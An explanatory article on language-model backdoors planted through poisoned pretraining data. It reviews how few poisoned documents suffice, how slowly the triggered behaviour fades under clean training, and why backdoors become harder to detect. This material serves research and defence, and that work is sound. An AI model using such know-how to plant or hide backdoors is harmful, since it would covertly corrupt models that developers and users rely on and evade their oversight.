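# How backdoors from poisoned pretraining data fade under clean training, and how data order changes this

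## What a pretraining backdoor is and how its persistence is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other pattern. The model behaves normally on all other input, so ordinary evaluations that don't include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor. A backdoor can enter a model through its training text. Developers collect much of this text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can post poisoned documents that link the trigger to the unwanted behaviour.

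After the last poisoned document, a model may still train on billions of words of ordinary text and then go through the fine-tuning that turns it into a product. Whether a backdoor survives this later training is a separate question from whether it formed.

### Pretraining, step by step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable next time. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the text comes from collections so large that checking individual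 documents by hand is virtually impossible. The training procedure itself treats a poisoned document like any other, so if gibberish follows the trigger in the document, gibberish becomes more probable after the trigger.

The changes come in steps. In one step the program runs a batch of text through the model, works out the direction in which each weight would have to move to reduce the error on that batch (the gradient), and moves all the weights a small distance that way. In the simplest version,

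w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · g(t),

where w(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient averaged over the batch, and η(t) for the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of the move. The optimisers in actual use rescale the gradient, but the learning rate keeps its role. Developers vary it over the run according to a plan, the learning-rate schedule, which typically rises briefly at the start and then falls for most of what remains. The same document can therefore move the weights further at one point in a run than at another.

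Pythia is an open family of language models with published training data and intermediate checkpoints. Its 6.9-billion-parameter model trains for 143,000 steps. Each step uses a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so the full run covers about 300 billion tokens. A thousand steps of further training is equivalent to 0.7% of that run.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at some training step, often with the optimiser's internal state. Researchers can test a checkpoint to see how the model behaves at that step, or resume training from it with different text. Post-training follows pretraining and consists of supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training and reinforcement learning. It makes the model follow instructions and, if it works, decline harmful requests.

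### The 72-model experiment

For some time, researchers described the danger of poisoned pretraining data in terms of the percentage of the data that was poisoned. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. In a trillion-token data set, the same share would be a billion tokens. Their simplest backdoor still had an effect at 0.001%. Stated as a percentage, the result is mildly reassuring about large models, because a fixed share of a growing data set soon becomes more text than an outsider could plausibly plant.

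In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share of poisoned data was the right quantity to consider. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents uniformly at random through each model's training text, which gave 12 set-ups. They added another 12 by training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each set-up with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

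The behaviour was gibberish: after the trigger, the model should produce random text, and otherwise write normally. The authors scored it by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, token by token. For a text of T tokens with probabilities p(1) to p(T),

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln p(i) ),

which is one divided by the (geometric) average probability of a token. If every token had a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity would be 100. Fluent prose scores low and random text scores high. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without, and took the rise in average perplexity from the plain prompts to the triggered ones. They counted a rise above 50 as success. That threshold is a judgement about where the text visibly falls apart, but little depends on it, since the successful models ended far above it.

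Every set-up with 250 or 500 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor by the end of training, but none with 100 did so reliably. The table gives the results for 250 documents and the standard amount of text. Its last two columns are approximate values read from curves in Anthropic's published account of the study.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Point in the run where gibberish begins to rise | Rise in perplexity late in the run |
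|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text gave it no protection. But comparing across sizes mixes two changes, because larger models might learn faster from each document and so make up for the dilution. The runs with half and double the text partly address this. Among the 600M models, the amount of text varied fourfold while the size stayed fixed, and the gibberish began after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each case, between 150 and 250.

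The experiment tested three doses, so its pass-or-fail results show only that the "near-constant" threshold lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. The curves are more informative. Gibberish began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7B and 13B models, after about 100 to 200 in the 2B models, and last of all in the 600M models. The number was not identical across sizes, and if anything the bigger models needed fewer. The runs with 100 documents ended at about the point where gibberish began to climb in the others, so their failure is poor evidence that 100 documents are harmless in general.

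The number of poisoned examples needed is not always 250, and seems to depend on the behaviour and the set-up. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs, all on one 4-billion-parameter model, that tested a different behaviour, hidden tool calls by an agent. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the data did not. But no run acquired the backdoor with fewer than 750 examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the training set, and success became common only from about 1,000. These figures are not directly comparable with the 250 because they come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13B parameters or for more harmful behaviours.

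Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on continued clean training, data order, learning rates and fine-tuning, each described below under its topic.

### The language switch and its scores

Researchers who want to follow a backdoor through pretraining have to pick a behaviour that is abnormal from the start, such as gibberish, which shows up in a raw checkpoint. Many backdoors that people worry about more do not show up there. Before post-training, a model will continue a harmful text with more harmful text whether or not anybody has poisoned it, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers becomes visible only once post-training has taught the model to refuse.

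Gibberish is also a rather crude behaviour, since the model's output simply collapses. A second backdoor makes a more specific change, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger and has to stay coherent. This backdoor was trained by resuming pretraining from existing checkpoints of the 6.9B Pythia model, mostly the one from halfway through its run, with poisoned text mixed in. The poisoned samples were far more concentrated than in the 72-model experiment. In the main mixtures, they made up between 10% and 50% of a poisoned batch, or about 100 to 500 samples in a single step. This matters when using the German backdoor to study persistence, because a model that sees hundreds of poisoned samples at once may not retain them in the same way as one that sees 250 poisoned documents one at a time over a whole run.

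Three scores describe the switch. Suppose, as an invented example, that the trigger were "copper lantern nine".

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. An English paragraph about bridges that ends in "copper lantern nine" counts towards it if the model continues in German.
- **Clean accuracy** is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. If the model continues 198 of 200 plain English paragraphs in English, its clean accuracy is 99%.
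- **Near-trigger accuracy** is the share of prompts with a similar but different phrase on which the model behaves normally. The paragraph about bridges, now ending in "copper lantern five", should get an English continuation.

ASR means little without clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. A model that always wrote German would have an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of zero, which would be an obvious fault rather than a backdoor. A model that switched to German after any odd phrase would have high ASR and clean accuracy but low near-trigger accuracy. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia models on batches made up entirely of poisoned text, clean accuracy stayed intact but near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat, so the model had at first tied German to something broader than the exact trigger.

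Retention is the fraction of an effect's peak size that remains after a given amount of further training. If ASR peaks at 90% and falls to 36% after a thousand clean steps, retention at that point is 0.4. The amount of training can be measured in steps, tokens or share of the run, and retention figures depend on which is used because these measures can diverge widely between a small model and a large one. Half the perplexity rise is also not equivalent to half the ASR, because ASR counts prompts while the perplexity score averages over them. A fall in that average could mean that fewer prompts trigger gibberish or that all of them trigger a milder kind.

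### Learned, still there, and released

Saying that a poisoned model "has" a backdoor can mean that it learned the behaviour at some point in training, that the behaviour is present at the end of pretraining, or that it is present in the model the public uses. Discussions of the 250-document result often don't distinguish between these meanings. The experiment provides evidence only about the first two, and about the second only under a certain condition.

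This result depends on the poisoned documents being scattered at random through the run. When N documents lie at uniformly random positions, the expected share of the run that remains after the last one is 1/(N+1). For 250 documents that is 0.4%, or about a billion of the 13B model's 260 billion tokens, and for 500 documents it is half as much. The models were therefore tested after very little clean training. The result applies when poison keeps arriving until the end of pretraining, in which case the model learns the behaviour and still shows it when pretraining stops. If the same 250 documents had all fallen in the first tenth of the run, the 13B model would have trained on about 234 billion tokens of clean text before the test, and the experiment gives no basis for predicting the outcome. Separate runs by the same team show that continued clean pretraining (further next-token training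 on ordinary text after the last poisoned document) lowers ASR slowly. Developers who shuffle all their data together are close to the case that was tested, while those who reserve the last part of a run for separately vetted data are closer to the untested one.

The scattered runs give one indirect hint about forgetting. In the 600M models with 250 poisoned documents, those documents were about 24 million tokens apart on average when the training text was halved, and about 96 million apart when it was doubled. If the model had forgotten much during each gap, the wider gaps should have delayed the backdoor, but they didn't noticeably do so. Forgetting over gaps of that length therefore seems to have been small compared with learning, but this doesn't show that it stays small over a hundred billion tokens.

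The 72-model experiment does not cover released models, and Souly and colleagues list persistence through realistic post-training among the things they did not assess. Post-training can weaken a backdoor, but it can also raise its measured success above the level at the end of pretraining. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a backdoor that produced gibberish survived post-training, while one meant to unlock harmful answers did not. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured low success right after pretraining and higher success after clean fine-tuning had taught the model the conversation format used in the test. A low score on the last pretraining checkpoint can therefore mean either that the backdoor is absent or that the model cannot yet express it in the form the test requires.

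## How fast the behaviour fades when pretraining continues on clean data

The most direct evidence comes from two tests that Souly and colleagues ran on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with the English-to-German backdoor. In both, they resumed pretraining from a saved checkpoint, added poisoned samples until the model switched languages reliably, and then continued on ordinary text alone while tracking ASR. They introduced the poison midway through pretraining in the halfway test and 1,000 steps before the end in the late test.

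| | Halfway test | Late test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | step 71,000 of 143,000 | step 142,000 of 143,000 |
| Poison | three mixtures of poisoned and clean samples, each until ASR was near 100% | five batches of nothing but poisoned samples |
| Learning rate | no figure published | the lowest in the schedule |
| Clean steps afterwards | at least 1,700, with some curves reaching 3,000 | 995 |
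| Clean tokens afterwards | 3.6 to 6.3 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Share of the full run | 1.2% to 2.1% | 0.7% |

The token figures follow from Pythia's batch size of about 2.1 million tokens per step. The original schedule had another 72,000 steps, or about 151 billion tokens, after step 71,000. The halfway test covered only 2% to 4% of that, so it does not show how much of a backdoor learned at the midpoint would remain when pretraining finished. Still, the conditions were close to those of real pretraining, because Souly and colleagues restored the optimiser's internal state along with the weights and kept the original batch size.

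### Three mixtures that faded differently

The mixtures in the halfway test differed in the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch and in how often poisoned batches appeared among clean ones. For each mixture, clean training began once ASR had levelled off near 100%. All three backdoors then weakened slowly, but by different amounts. One backdoor lost ASR faster than another at first, but its ASR was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

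This crossing cannot be explained by giving each backdoor a single fading rate, such as a half-life. Suppose that ASR after s clean steps were f(k·s), where f is the same falling curve for every backdoor and k is how fast a particular backdoor moves along it. The backdoor with the larger k would then have the lower ASR at every step after the start, so the two curves would never cross. These backdoors must therefore differ in at least two ways, perhaps in how quickly the first part of the effect disappears and how much is left after that. A retention figure means little without the number of clean steps, because the ranking of two backdoors can reverse with further training.

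It is hard to draw further conclusions from the three curves. Training on each mixture continued until its ASR levelled off, so the mixtures may differ in the total amount of poison as well as in its arrangement. ASR also has a ceiling, so backdoors that look equally strong at the start of clean training may not be. A model that gives German a slightly higher probability than English after the trigger and a model that gives it a much higher one will both score close to 100%, but a smaller change will make the first start producing English continuations. With so few curves, chance differences between training runs could also account for some of the pattern. Three cases are too few to support a rule about which mixtures produce lasting backdoors, and Souly and colleagues decline to draw one.

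The speeds at which the behaviour fades in the halfway and late tests also can't be compared directly. Souly and colleagues copied most of the training configuration from each checkpoint, except the learning-rate scheduler, and they don't report the learning rate for the halfway test. If it was close to Pythia's original rate at that point, the weights moved further per step than in the late test, which would tend to erase more of the behaviour.

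### A decline that slows down

The five poisoned batches in the late test contained 5,120 samples. Over the 995 clean steps that followed, ASR fell slowly, approximately with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the backdoor was still present when the schedule ended. Souly and colleagues conclude that even a very small amount of poison, five batches out of 143,000 (about 0.0035%), can leave a somewhat successful attack. But the number of samples matters more than their share of the run, and 5,120 is about 20 times the 250 documents of the 72-model experiment. The survival of this backdoor is therefore weak evidence that one learned from a few hundred documents would also survive.

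A logarithmic decline has the form

ASR(s) ≈ a − b · ln(s),

where s is the number of clean steps since the last poisoned batch, a is the level after the first clean step, and b sets the steepness. Every doubling of s costs the same number of percentage points, b · ln 2. The loss in any single step is about b/s, so step 1,000 removes only a hundredth of what step 10 removed. If the pattern continued, the model would need until about step 99,000 to lose as much ASR again as it lost between steps 10 and 995. That is more than two-thirds of an entire Pythia run, and the figure is the same whatever the value of b.

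The formula cannot hold for all s, because it has no finite value at s = 0 and eventually gives an ASR below zero. The real curve must depart from it at some point, but 995 steps are too few to show where. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of curve matters. All three curves start at about 100% and pass through 70% at step 1,000. In the power law, ASR is proportional to s raised to a small negative power. In the last column, each clean step removes the same fraction of the remaining ASR.

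| Clean steps | Logarithmic | Power law | Fixed fraction lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 100% |
| 100 | 80% | 79% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3,000 | 65% | 66% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 62% | 3% |
| 72,000 | 51% | 56% | 0% |

The shape that Souly and colleagues observed is evidence against the last column, but some theoretical work assumes something close to it. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) analyses training in which some steps are honest and others malicious, and describes fading through a decay factor, which sets the proportional reduction in ASR after each clean update. In that model, a long enough run of consecutive honest steps removes the backdoor completely. If the true decline is logarithmic, the factor rises towards one as training continues, and a forecast from early data will overestimate how much the backdoor fades.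 In the invented logarithmic example, ASR falls from 100% to 80% in the first 100 steps. Someone who assumed that it would keep falling by the same fraction every 100 steps would predict 11% at step 1,000, when the actual value is 70%.

A curve of 995 steps is much less useful for distinguishing the logarithm from the power law, since the two differ by only about a percentage point over that range. The logarithmic curve in the table reaches zero at 10 billion steps, when the power law still leaves about 30%, but no training run is that long. A more practical concern is that the real process might follow neither curve and instead speed up or slow down.

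Later experiments give some support to that worry. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied several open models. They planted eight backdoors in one of them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, through 50 steps of continued pretraining, then trained copies of the model to ignore one trigger at a time. During this training, they compared the ASR of the other backdoors with the changes in the model's internal activations. ASR tended to stay high until the activations had shifted far enough, then dropped sharply. This suggests that ASR can be a poor measure of how far a backdoor has weakened inside the model. It does not predict a sudden drop under clean pretraining, because training against a trigger is a much stronger intervention than training on ordinary text.

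Bouger and colleagues also trained a control copy on clean, trigger-free text to check for natural forgetting, and found no effect on ASR. Their removal runs lasted 20 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. If the control was equally long, it trained on about 84 million tokens, equivalent to 40 Pythia steps. A steep logarithmic decline that began at the first step would have been visible by then. Perhaps the slope was small in this set-up, or the backdoors were so much stronger than maximum ASR required that early weakening didn't lower it. Either way, the run was too short to confirm or contradict what happened to Pythia over thousands of steps.

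### A weaker backdoor that is also more precise

In the late test, near-trigger accuracy dipped during the batches of pure poison, then quickly recovered to nearly 100% during clean training, while ASR was still slowly declining. The model stopped responding to phrases similar to the trigger well before it stopped responding to the trigger itself.

With the invented trigger "copper lantern nine", for example, 95% of prompts ending in the trigger might get a German continuation right after the poisoned batches, as might 20% of those ending in "copper lantern five". Several hundred clean steps later, those figures might be 75% and 1%. The trigger now works less reliably, but similar phrases almost never set off the backdoor by accident.

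Souly and colleagues report the recovery but do not test its cause. A plausible explanation is that every sample in the poisoned batches contained the trigger, so nothing in those five steps penalised the model for also responding to other odd phrases. Ordinary English text does penalise this, because it is full of unusual word combinations followed by more English. The response to similar phrases was also weaker to begin with, so a small shift in the weights would be enough to restore English after them but not after the exact trigger.

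The halfway test fits this explanation, since its poisoned batches also contained clean samples and near-trigger accuracy did not drop. The recovery may therefore occur only in models that have just trained on a concentrated burst of poison. When a few hundred poisoned documents are scattered among billions of tokens, the model trains on both clean and poisoned text from the start, so later clean training may add little precision.

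Where the recovery does happen, it makes backdoors harder to detect, as Souly and colleagues point out. A tester who doesn't know the trigger relies partly on the test set happening to contain a phrase close enough to it to set off the behaviour. This is most likely to work soon after the poisoning and becomes less likely as clean training continues. This suggests that a developer who keeps intermediate checkpoints might find a backdoor more easily in one saved shortly after a suspect batch of data than in the finished model, although neither test included this comparison.

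Ordinary capability tests do not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. After the 995 clean steps, the backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight benchmarks that Souly and colleagues ran. Hu and colleagues also found little difference when they poisoned models with a different backdoor during pretraining. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%.

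### What the gaps between poisoned documents imply

Both Pythia tests began with concentrated poison, but in the 72-model experiment the poisoned documents were far apart, and each gap between them was in effect a short period of clean training. Souly and colleagues did not design that experiment to measure forgetting, so any conclusions drawn from the gaps in this report are inferences.

With 250 poisoned documents and the standard amount of training text, a poisoned document appeared about every 1.04 billion tokens for the 13B model and every 48 million for the 600M model. Both models learned the backdoor, even though the gaps were about 22 times as long for the larger one. The documents' effects could not have added up if clean text had erased most of each document's effect before the next one appeared.

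A simple model makes this more exact. Let each poisoned document add one unit to the strength of the backdoor, and let a fraction r of the accumulated strength survive each gap. After n documents the strength is

x(n) = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1) = (1 − r^n) / (1 − r).

Suppose each poisoned document adds one unit to the backdoor's strength, and the model keeps a fraction r of that strength across the clean text between one poisoned document and the next. If r is 0.9, the strength never exceeds 10 units, however many poisoned documents the model sees. If the model needs 100 units to produce gibberish and sees 250 poisoned documents, it has to keep about 99.1% of the strength across each gap. For the 13B model, that would mean losing less than 1% over a billion tokens of clean text.

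But if larger models learn more from each document, the 13B model might need to retain the equivalent of only five or ten documents to acquire the backdoor, so it could still do so despite forgetting a good deal between poisoned documents.

The runs with half and double the text largely avoid this problem and also allow a rough estimate of the forgetting. Suppose the 600M models, whose average gaps ranged from 24 million to 96 million tokens, had lost 1% of the backdoor's strength for every 24 million clean tokens. Then 250 documents would have built up a strength of 92 units with half the text, but no more than 25 units with double the text, where the loss per gap would have been about 4%. A difference that large would have been obvious, so the true loss was probably well below 1% per 24 million tokens.

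Forgetting may not have been zero, however. If it were 0.1% per 24 million tokens and the threshold were 150 units, gibberish would begin after about 162 documents in the run with half the text and about 228 in the run with double the text. Both numbers are within the observed range of 150 to 250. The comparison therefore puts only an upper limit on forgetting, and a rate too low to detect here could still add up over a hundred billion tokens.

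The 2B models extend the comparison to longer gaps between poisoned documents, from 80 million tokens with half the training text to 320 million with double. The backdoor formed in those runs too, and the models began producing gibberish after about 100 to 200 poisoned documents. But the 13B model's gaps were more than three times the longest of these, and Souly and colleagues did not vary the amount of text at that size. So the 13B model may still have forgotten more over its longer gaps and made up for it by learning more from each poisoned document.

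The argument also relies on gaps measured in tokens, but forgetting happens through weight updates. If the larger models trained with larger batches, they made fewer updates per token, so their gaps differed from the smaller models' by less than 22-fold when counted in updates.

The logarithmic decline in the late Pythia test also gives reason to question the assumption that a fixed fraction of the effect survives each stretch of text. Under that assumption, a model that keeps 99% of the effect across one gap between poisoned documents keeps only 80% across a gap 22 times as long. If the decline is logarithmic, the longer gap adds between four and five doublings, each of which removes the same small amount. The length of the gaps would then matter little, which would help explain why the required number of poisoned documents changes so little as the training text grows. But the Pythia curve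 followed a burst of 5,120 samples, and the effect of a single document may fade differently.

Similar backdoors have formed in much longer training runs. *Gaperon* (2025) describes French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers added harmless backdoors that switch the output from English to French or German. They spread 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger through the training text, and each sample appeared once. At the end of training, the triggers worked on 89.6% to 99.3% of prompts, with the lowest figures for the smallest model.

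The models could have reached these high success rates at the end of training whether they kept nearly everything from the early poisoned samples or almost nothing, because new ones kept arriving throughout the run. The last 1% of the run alone would have contained about 256 samples for each trigger, roughly the number of documents that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. With 25,600 samples in 2 to 4 trillion tokens, the average gap between samples was about 80 to 160 million tokens, no longer than the gaps in the 2B runs. The developers take the result as a sign that such backdoors can persist robustly throughout training, even when trillions of tokens dilute the poison, but it supports this only for training in which poison keeps arriving.

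## Why clean text without the trigger can still erode the response to it

Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so clean training gives the model almost no examples of an English continuation after it. The German response weakens anyway because every document changes weights that the model also uses for other text.

The Pythia tests tracked the model's outputs, so they show that the backdoor faded but not why. The explanations below come from the mathematics of training and from experiments on other kinds of forgetting. All are plausible for a pretraining backdoor, but most of the evidence for them comes from other settings.

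### What one clean step does to the triggered response

Let L_b be the loss on triggered text, meaning the model's average error in predicting the backdoor's output after the trigger. The higher this loss, the weaker the backdoor. Let g_b be the gradient of L_b, and g_c the gradient on a clean batch. A clean step moves the weights by −η · g_c, and if the step is small, the loss on triggered text changes by

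L_b(w − η·g_c) − L_b(w) ≈ −η · (g_b · g_c).

The inner product g_b · g_c is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01, and raising either weight strengthens the backdoor, with g_b = (−1, −1). The table shows three possible clean batches.

| Clean gradient | Change in the weights | Inner product | Change in backdoor loss | Backdoor |
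|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | (+0.03, −0.01) | 2 | −0.02 | stronger |
| (2, −2) | (−0.02, +0.02) | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| (3, 1) | (−0.03, −0.01) | −4 | +0.04 | weaker |

None of these batches needs to contain the trigger. Their effect on the backdoor depends only on how they move the two weights.

With billions of weights, most inner products are probably small relative to the lengths of the gradients. Two random directions in a space of 6.9 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. Real gradients are not random, but if they are also nearly orthogonal, that would help explain why the backdoor fades slowly. The backdoor can fade through this first-order effect only if the products are negative on balance.

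### Drift, restored preferences and weight decay

Drift is one way clean training can erode a backdoor. Clean batches keep moving the shared weights for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, so some strengthen it slightly and others weaken it, and these effects largely cancel. If each batch changed the backdoor loss by 0.001 in a random direction, a thousand batches would typically change it by only about 0.03. A consistent push of 0.0001 per batch would change it by 0.1 over the same thousand batches.

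Drift in the weights can still damage a well-learned backdoor, because the backdoor's loss is near a minimum and a large enough move in almost any direction raises it. Weight changes can damage ordinary abilities in the same way, even when they don't contradict anything the model has learned. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter model on 24 billion tokens in the standard way, then rounded its weights to 4 bits, which raised its loss on pretraining text by 0.14. Adding random noise to the weights also raised the loss.

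A second route, the restored preference for ordinary continuations, produces a consistent push. Late in clean training, the average clean gradient is small. A poisoned step then moves the weights by −η · g_b, away from the point that suited clean text. If H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which describes its curvature, this move creates a clean gradient of about −η · H_c g_b. The inner product with the backdoor gradient is then

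g_b · g_c ≈ −η · g_bᵀ H_c g_b,

which cannot be positive if the clean loss has no downward curvature. The poisoned step has itself created the gradient that opposes it, and clean training reverses the move wherever it made ordinary text harder to predict.

Suppose the two-weight model predicts clean text best when both weights are zero, and the clean loss has curvature 4 along the first weight and 0.04 along the second. Poisoning has raised both weights to 1. The clean gradient is then (4, 0.04), and its inner product with g_b is −4.04. Each clean step multiplies the first weight by 0.96 and the second by 0.9996. If the sum of the weights measures the backdoor's strength, 49% of that strength remains after 100 steps, about a third after 1,000 and 1% after 10,000.

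The backdoor fades quickly and then slowly because clean text constrains the first weight much more tightly than the second. With three or more levels of curvature, the fading curves of two backdoors could also cross, as in the halfway Pythia test. One backdoor might lose part of its effect almost at once and keep the rest for a long time, while the other loses all of its effect at a moderate pace.

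For the language switch, this preference is for continuing English text in English. Suppose the trigger adds 5 units to the score for German, while the rest of the context gives English a lead of 3. The probability of German is 1/(1 + e^−(5−3)), or 88%. If clean training leaves the trigger's 5 units unchanged but raises the English lead to 4.5, the probability falls to 62%, and at a lead of 6 it falls to 27%.

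This effect gradually fades because, in next-token training, the push on a wrong token's score is proportional to the probability the model gave it. A model that gives German a 5% chance after plain English receives 50 times the correction of one that gives it 0.1%. In the late Pythia test, clean accuracy had not dropped, so the model probably had little preference to restore on plain prompts. Near-trigger accuracy had dropped and then recovered, so restored preference is a more convincing explanation there.

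The third route, weight decay, does not depend on the text. Many training recipes shrink each weight slightly at every step by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a small constant. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, and no other updates, a weight would shrink by 1% over 1,000 steps and by 51% over 72,000. Clean training counteracts this shrinkage where it worsens predictions on ordinary text, but not where it affects only the backdoor. At settings like these, weight decay would explain little of a decline over 1,000 steps, though it could matter over a long run if the learning rate stayed high.

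### A token that never appears in clean text

If clean text didn't constrain a weight, the weight would keep the value poisoning gave it, apart from changes due to weight decay. Some weights in the input embedding come close to this. The embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a token's row each time the token occurs. The gradient for a row is the sum of the contributions from those occurrences, so if a token never occurs in a batch, its row gets no gradient from the data.

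The trigger token's embedding row may still move a little. The optimiser's momentum can keep changing it for a few dozen steps after the last poisoned batch, and weight decay shrinks it if applied to embeddings. In models that also use the embedding table to score possible next tokens, the row does get a gradient from clean text, because the model gives every token some probability and training lowers the probability of tokens that don't come next.

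The model could lose the response even if the trigger's embedding row stayed unchanged. Later layers have to turn that embedding into a German continuation, and training on clean text keeps changing those layers.

A trigger of several words gets much less protection, because the tokenizer splits it into common words or word pieces. In the invented trigger "copper lantern nine", all three words occur in ordinary text. If "nine" made up one token in 10,000, a Pythia batch of 2.1 million tokens would contain about 210 occurrences, so every clean step would update its embedding row. English text would also follow most of those occurrences. Only the combination of words is unusual, and the model has no embedding row for a combination, so it has to recognise the phrase in layers it also uses for other text.

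The zero gradient follows from how the embedding table works, but how much it slows the fading of a real backdoor has to be measured. The Pythia tests do not show this because they did not separate changes in the embeddings from changes in later layers.

### Behaviour that holds only in a narrow region

The first-order formula has little to say about a backdoor that the model has learned well, since g_b is then close to zero. The next term in the expansion becomes the important one:

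L_b(w + Δ) − L_b(w) ≈ g_b · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_b Δ,

where Δ is the total change in the weights and H_b is the curvature matrix of the backdoor loss. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if the loss rises gently. Suppose the weights move by 0.1. In a direction with curvature 2, the backdoor loss rises by only 0.01. In a direction with curvature 200, it rises by 1, which is enough to reduce the probability of a German token from 90% to 33%. A behaviour at a sharp minimum therefore survives only in a narrow region of weight space, and a small drift can take the model out of it.

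*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that conventional poisoning by fine-tuning often leaves models in such a region, so modest drift during later fine-tuning can remove the backdoor.

Watts and colleagues tested the same idea on ordinary abilities. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters, some with a standard optimiser and some with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. They then fine-tuned the models on code, mathematics, instructions or music, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text. After fine-tuning on code, this loss had risen by 0.5 for the standard 60-million-parameter model and by 0.1 for a sharpness-aware model that did equally well on the new task.

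The benefit was smaller but still present in a 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues trained two copies of it on another 50 billion tokens, one with sharpness-aware minimisation and one with the standard method. The sharpness-aware copy forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on one mathematics data set, 22% less on another and 35% less on instructions. After fine-tuning on music, it forgot no less than the standard copy.

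They also checked whether curvature explained the difference. For fine-tuning runs on the 60-million-parameter models, they compared the actual rise in loss with half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction. The formula usually overestimated the rise, so it was more useful as a rough upper limit than as a prediction, and it was less accurate for models with more pretraining. Sharpness-aware models had lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, as they should if curvature explains the difference.

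These experiments provide good evidence that curvature affects forgetting, but they measured only the curvature of the loss on ordinary pretraining text. Flattening that loss may not flatten the loss on triggered text, so these results don't show whether sharpness-aware pretraining would make a backdoor easier or harder for the model to forget.

The closest evidence from backdoors planted through continued pretraining comes from Bouger and colleagues, who saw ASR drop suddenly when they trained against a trigger. A sudden drop is what we would expect if the behaviour held within a region and failed at its edge. But they tracked activations rather than weights, and their result doesn't show that clean pretraining moves a model out of such a region.

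Random drift through a narrow region also doesn't explain why fading slows down. In a random walk, the squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the backdoor loss should rise at a steady rate. The decline in the late Pythia test was roughly logarithmic, which fits better with clean text reversing the poison's effect quickly in some directions and slowly in others.

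### A theory of poisoning and clean performance

The same combination of fast and slow directions appears in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* by Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), though the theory concerns a different outcome. It predicts how much a model's performance on clean text worsens as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, increases. In pretraining runs with matched poisoned and clean models, the relative rise in clean-text perplexity was approximately

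Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where C and a are fitted constants and a was not a whole number. Some of the runs used language-switching poison, but even there the score was perplexity on clean text, not attack success.

A smooth loss would normally give a = 2, so the fractional exponent needs an explanation. A small share ε of poison shifts the optimal weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that shift. Halving the poison would then cut the increase in loss by three-quarters.

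To obtain other exponents, Halder and colleagues solved a much simpler problem, a linear regression in which each training example affects one weight. The frequency of examples larger than t falls as t^−q, so very large examples are rare but not negligible. Poisoned examples have shifted labels. The fitting procedure clips large values at a threshold. A higher threshold retains more information from the rare, large clean examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence, so the best threshold depends on ε.

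With that threshold, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) when the number of weights stays in fixed proportion to the number of examples, and as ε^(2−2/q) when examples vastly outnumber weights. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so halving a small poisoned share cuts the damage by about 29% in the first case and by half in the second. The exponents differ because a poisoned example can dominate a weight that few clean examples affect, while plentiful clean examples dilute its effect. Simulations of the regression matched both exponents.

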